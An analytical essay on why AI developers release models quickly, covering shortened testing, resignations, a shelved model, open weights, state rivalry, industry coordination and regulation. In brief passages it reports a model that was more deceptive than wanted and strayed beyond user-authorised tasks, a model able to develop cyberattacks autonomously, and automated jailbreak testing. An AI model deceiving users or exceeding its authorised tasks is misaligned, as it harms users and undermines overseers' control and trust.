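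In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process linked the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI published its revised framework, with the clause about rivals, shortly after reports of the shortened reviews. The revised framework relied on automated tests alongside more detailed reviews. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) describes greater automation as a way to speed up product development, but says OpenAI had not abandoned human testing.

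A company can do as much testing in fewer days by running many automated tests at once. No team of people could have matched OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks before its GPT-5.6 preview. But automated tests mostly cover problems that somebody has already thought of. A week of testing would have missed some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities, which one tester told the Financial Times had come to light only after two months.

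Most of the people who described the hurried tests were anonymous, but OpenAI did not deny that testing periods had become shorter. It disputed only that this made the tests worse. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many serious problems it found on each day of testing. If it was still finding them at a steady rate when testing stopped, it probably stopped too soon.

### Staff who left

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes his warning that the people building these systems "earnestly believe" AI could kill everybody by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), agreed and put the risk above 10% within ten years. He did not resign, and he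 considered current models low-risk.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, has left the company. In October, Digital Market Reports wrote that he had called its culture "broken". According to the same article, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Robinson's opinion deserves attention because someone in his job would know what the tests found and how long they took.

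Trent regards Anthropic's warnings about extinction as marketing, but a resignation is hard to explain that way, because the person gives up a well-paid job and harms the company's reputation. But people who resign in protest are the ones who disagree most, so they aren't a fair sample of the staff. And Coxon's warning was about AI killing everyone, which could happen without any malicious user. These departures are good evidence that some well-informed employees thought their companies were moving too fast, but poor evidence that the companies neglected safeguards against misuse or that money was the reason.

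### A product OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than OpenAI wanted and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

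This is a clear case of a commercial company with close rivals giving up sales because of its own safety tests. It counts against any theory that such a company will always release a model as soon as it can. But it doesn't show how OpenAI would treat a model whose only fault was that criminals found it useful. Customers don't want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and they would blame OpenAI for the damage. Selling the model could have cost OpenAI money, so even a company that cared only about profit might have shelved it.

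The alignment faults stopped a product, but OpenAI responded to the danger of misuse by adding conditions to a release. It concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra had reached the critical level for cyber capability. Given the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned to release it, with stronger safeguards. That may have been the right decision, since good safeguards can block much of the misuse without affecting most customers, whereas a filter can't make a deceptive model honest.

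Anthropic's treatment of Mythos Preview is better evidence that a company will give up sales to protect outsiders. Its customers would have gained from the model, and most of the harm would have fallen on other people. But Anthropic was ahead of its rivals in April, and competition should matter least to a company that is ahead. Nine weeks later it began selling Fable, with safeguards, a month before OpenAI's comparable model went on sale to everyone. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has given up revenue or large parts of its lead "at many points". Outsiders can't tell how much without sales forecasts from before and after those decisions.

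The Grok case fits the externality explanation better than anything in the safety policies. xAI first responded to the misuse by limiting image editing to paying users, but most of the victims were not paying users. xAI also competes with other chatbot makers for attention, so the case doesn't separate the effect of the externality from that of competition.

### Developers with nothing to sell

OpenAI's history shows that rivalry can come before sales. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, with no product and no investors expecting a return. In an email that May, made public through a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, Sam Altman wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to stop competing with any careful project that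 came close to building human-level AI first.

OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, a month after it withheld the full GPT-2, and its releases then became more controlled. It gave away GPT-2's weights but sold GPT-3, in 2020, only as a hosted service. It explained that sales would help pay for research and that hosting would make misuse easier to stop. A company that charges for each request has a financial reason to keep its weights private, which also lets it ban criminals. The profit motive therefore seems to have made OpenAI's releases easier to control, but the same income later gave the company a reason to launch quickly.

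Academic and volunteer groups have released models early without selling them, so early release doesn't require a profit motive. Examples include EleutherAI's GPT-J, the apparent basis of WormGPT, and Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers put online in March 2023. The Stanford researchers took the demonstration down about a week later because of its cost and weak filters, but the code and training data stayed public. Researchers compete for credit, which Hill and Stein found leads to hurried work, and some believe that publishing is right in itself. However, these groups' models were much weaker than the best commercial ones of their time.

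Profit-seeking companies that give weights away are harder to classify, because a free release can still be commercially motivated. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a report from a European think tank, lists several motives. Some companies believe in open science, or think that public scrutiny finds more faults than their own tests. Others want to make AI models cheap and plentiful, so that people build on theirs or buy their other products. A company that sells cloud computing can profit when thousands of businesses run its free model.

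The externality may be larger for free weights than for hosted models. The developer can't see who misuses downloaded weights, so victims can seldom trace the harm back to the developer. The developer also has no criminal customers to ban and saves the cost of monitoring. CFG reports that Meta published its Llama 4 weights without a public assessment under its own safety framework. But OpenAI delayed its first open-weight model since GPT-2, citing safety. Both were large commercial developers, so the profit motive alone can't explain the difference.

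CFG also describes how one developer's release can undo another's caution. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Opus 4 might help people make weapons and put it behind stricter protections, while DeepSeek published a model that did better on some general benchmarks. CFG acknowledges that those benchmarks didn't measure the abilities that worried Anthropic. DeepSeek's model may have been less dangerous in biology, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the developers' standards were inconsistent than that Anthropic's precaution was wasted.

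### Rivalry between states

Governments can compete over AI without selling anything. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, argues that a regulator would create long queues of models awaiting approval and "handicap the U.S. relative to China". Anthropic's Amodei supports more regulation than Sacks does but shares this worry, and writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. CFG describes the French company Mistral's open models as part of France's attempt to become independent in AI.

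Rivalry with China explains fast development better than it explains early public release. A government that feared China's progress would want its own army, spies and scientists to have the best model, but it wouldn't need to offer that model to every subscriber. Public access might even help China, which could train its own models on the answers. But sales pay for the next model, so a government that wants its companies to stay ahead may be reluctant to delay their products. A state may also want foreigners to build on its companies' models, and releasing model weights for free is a good way to encourage this.

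The US government's actions in June 2026 fit this distinction. It continued to promote American development, but it delayed sales of Fable and GPT-5.6 by weeks despite concern about China.

### Calls to slow down together

In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on developers to improve their models more slowly. Amodei wrote that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks worse, so the argument blames profit and competition together. The plan has three steps:

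1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic adopted this step without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Trent reports that the heads of rival companies, including Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, agreed within hours. Competition would explain this well, because each company could slow down without falling behind. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But the proposal would also suit whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic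 was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

The leading company's support for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence about its motives. Support would be stronger evidence if it came from a company that was behind and would lose its chance to catch up.

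Karpf mainly objects that the industry would be policing itself. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

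OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in November and proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The shared measure would be perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Altman and Greg Brockman repeated the call for common standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their proposal, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each agreed threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises their reasoning that a developer holding back alone can fall behind competitors. OpenAI said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

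Perplexity alone would be a weak guide to misuse, though OpenAI proposes using it with other tests. Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's gains to post-training, which can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. The proposals also mostly address the speed of development and the fear of losing control of AI. Slower development would still help defenders by giving them more time to repair their systems before each new generation of models, but it wouldn't stop a company from selling an existing model with weak safeguards.

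### The antitrust suit

Antitrust law makes such agreements risky. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. The subscribers viewed the leaders' public support for a slowdown as an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In a November publication by the US Chamber of Commerce, most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

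If companies hurry because of competition, a waiver or clear guidance would reduce misuse, because fear of antitrust lawsuits keeps them from agreeing to wait. If they hurry mainly because they bear only a small part of the harm, a waiver would achieve much less, because they would agree on too short a delay. They might also use the waiver to make agreements that benefit them and hurt their customers.

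The plaintiffs are subscribers, who lose if better products arrive later or cost more. Victims of scams and fake images might want the opposite outcome, but they are not part of the case. The lawsuit could help answer the question of motive if it makes internal messages about release dates public, as Musk's lawsuit did with messages from OpenAI's early years.

### Laws that bind every developer

A law can remove the advantage of being less careful even if rivals don't trust each other. California's SB 53 applies to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars and to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. *Beware delaying public deployment* explains that before releasing a model, these developers must publish a report on catastrophic risks, their evaluations and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act imposes the same requirements from the start of 2027.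 The EU AI Act applies from $10^{25}$ operations and also requires developers to reduce the risks they find if they want to sell in the EU.

SB 53 requires every covered company to do some of the same work, so none gains by skipping it. But a company can publish its report and launch the same day, and the law does not require the government to approve the model. Its thresholds for computing operations and company size can also miss dangerous models, because a developer that trains more efficiently may build one with fewer operations, and a small company can publish weights as dangerous as a large one's.

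OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules, and it uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. The rival clause is in the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary. Competition can therefore still lead OpenAI to weaken the practices that exceed the legal minimum, though OpenAI can't lawfully fall below that minimum.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, but none has become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three proposals in December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies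 and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

The two explanations for early release give different reasons to want each kind of rule.

| Measure | Effect if competition is the cause | Effect if the externality is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between companies | Longer delays, if each can check on the others | Only the delay that suits the companies |
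| Required risk reports (SB 53, RAISE Act) | No gain from skipping the assessment, but still a gain from launching first | Bad publicity for careless companies, but no payment to victims |
| Approval before release (MONITOR Act) | No covered company can launch first by testing less | Useful if the regulator counts the harm to outsiders |
| Liability for harm | A smaller gain from launching first | Companies bear more of the harm they cause |

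Approval before release would work under either explanation if the regulator is competent and quick. The disadvantage, as Sacks describes, is that models would have to wait for approval, which would delay defenders' access too. Liability would also help in both cases, and it wouldn't require a regulator to judge each model. But as Transformer describes it, the SAFE AI Act's liability covers a model's unintended actions, such as breaking into another company during a test. A criminal who uses a model for fraud intends the harm, so the rule might not cover the cases that matter most for misuse.

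Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. That is more than twice AISI's highest recent estimate of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones in cyber skills, so by then anyone could probably download a model as good at hacking as today's best closed ones. The EU can bar a foreign company from selling to Europeans, and Congress could do the same for Americans, but neither can recall weights that a developer abroad has already published.
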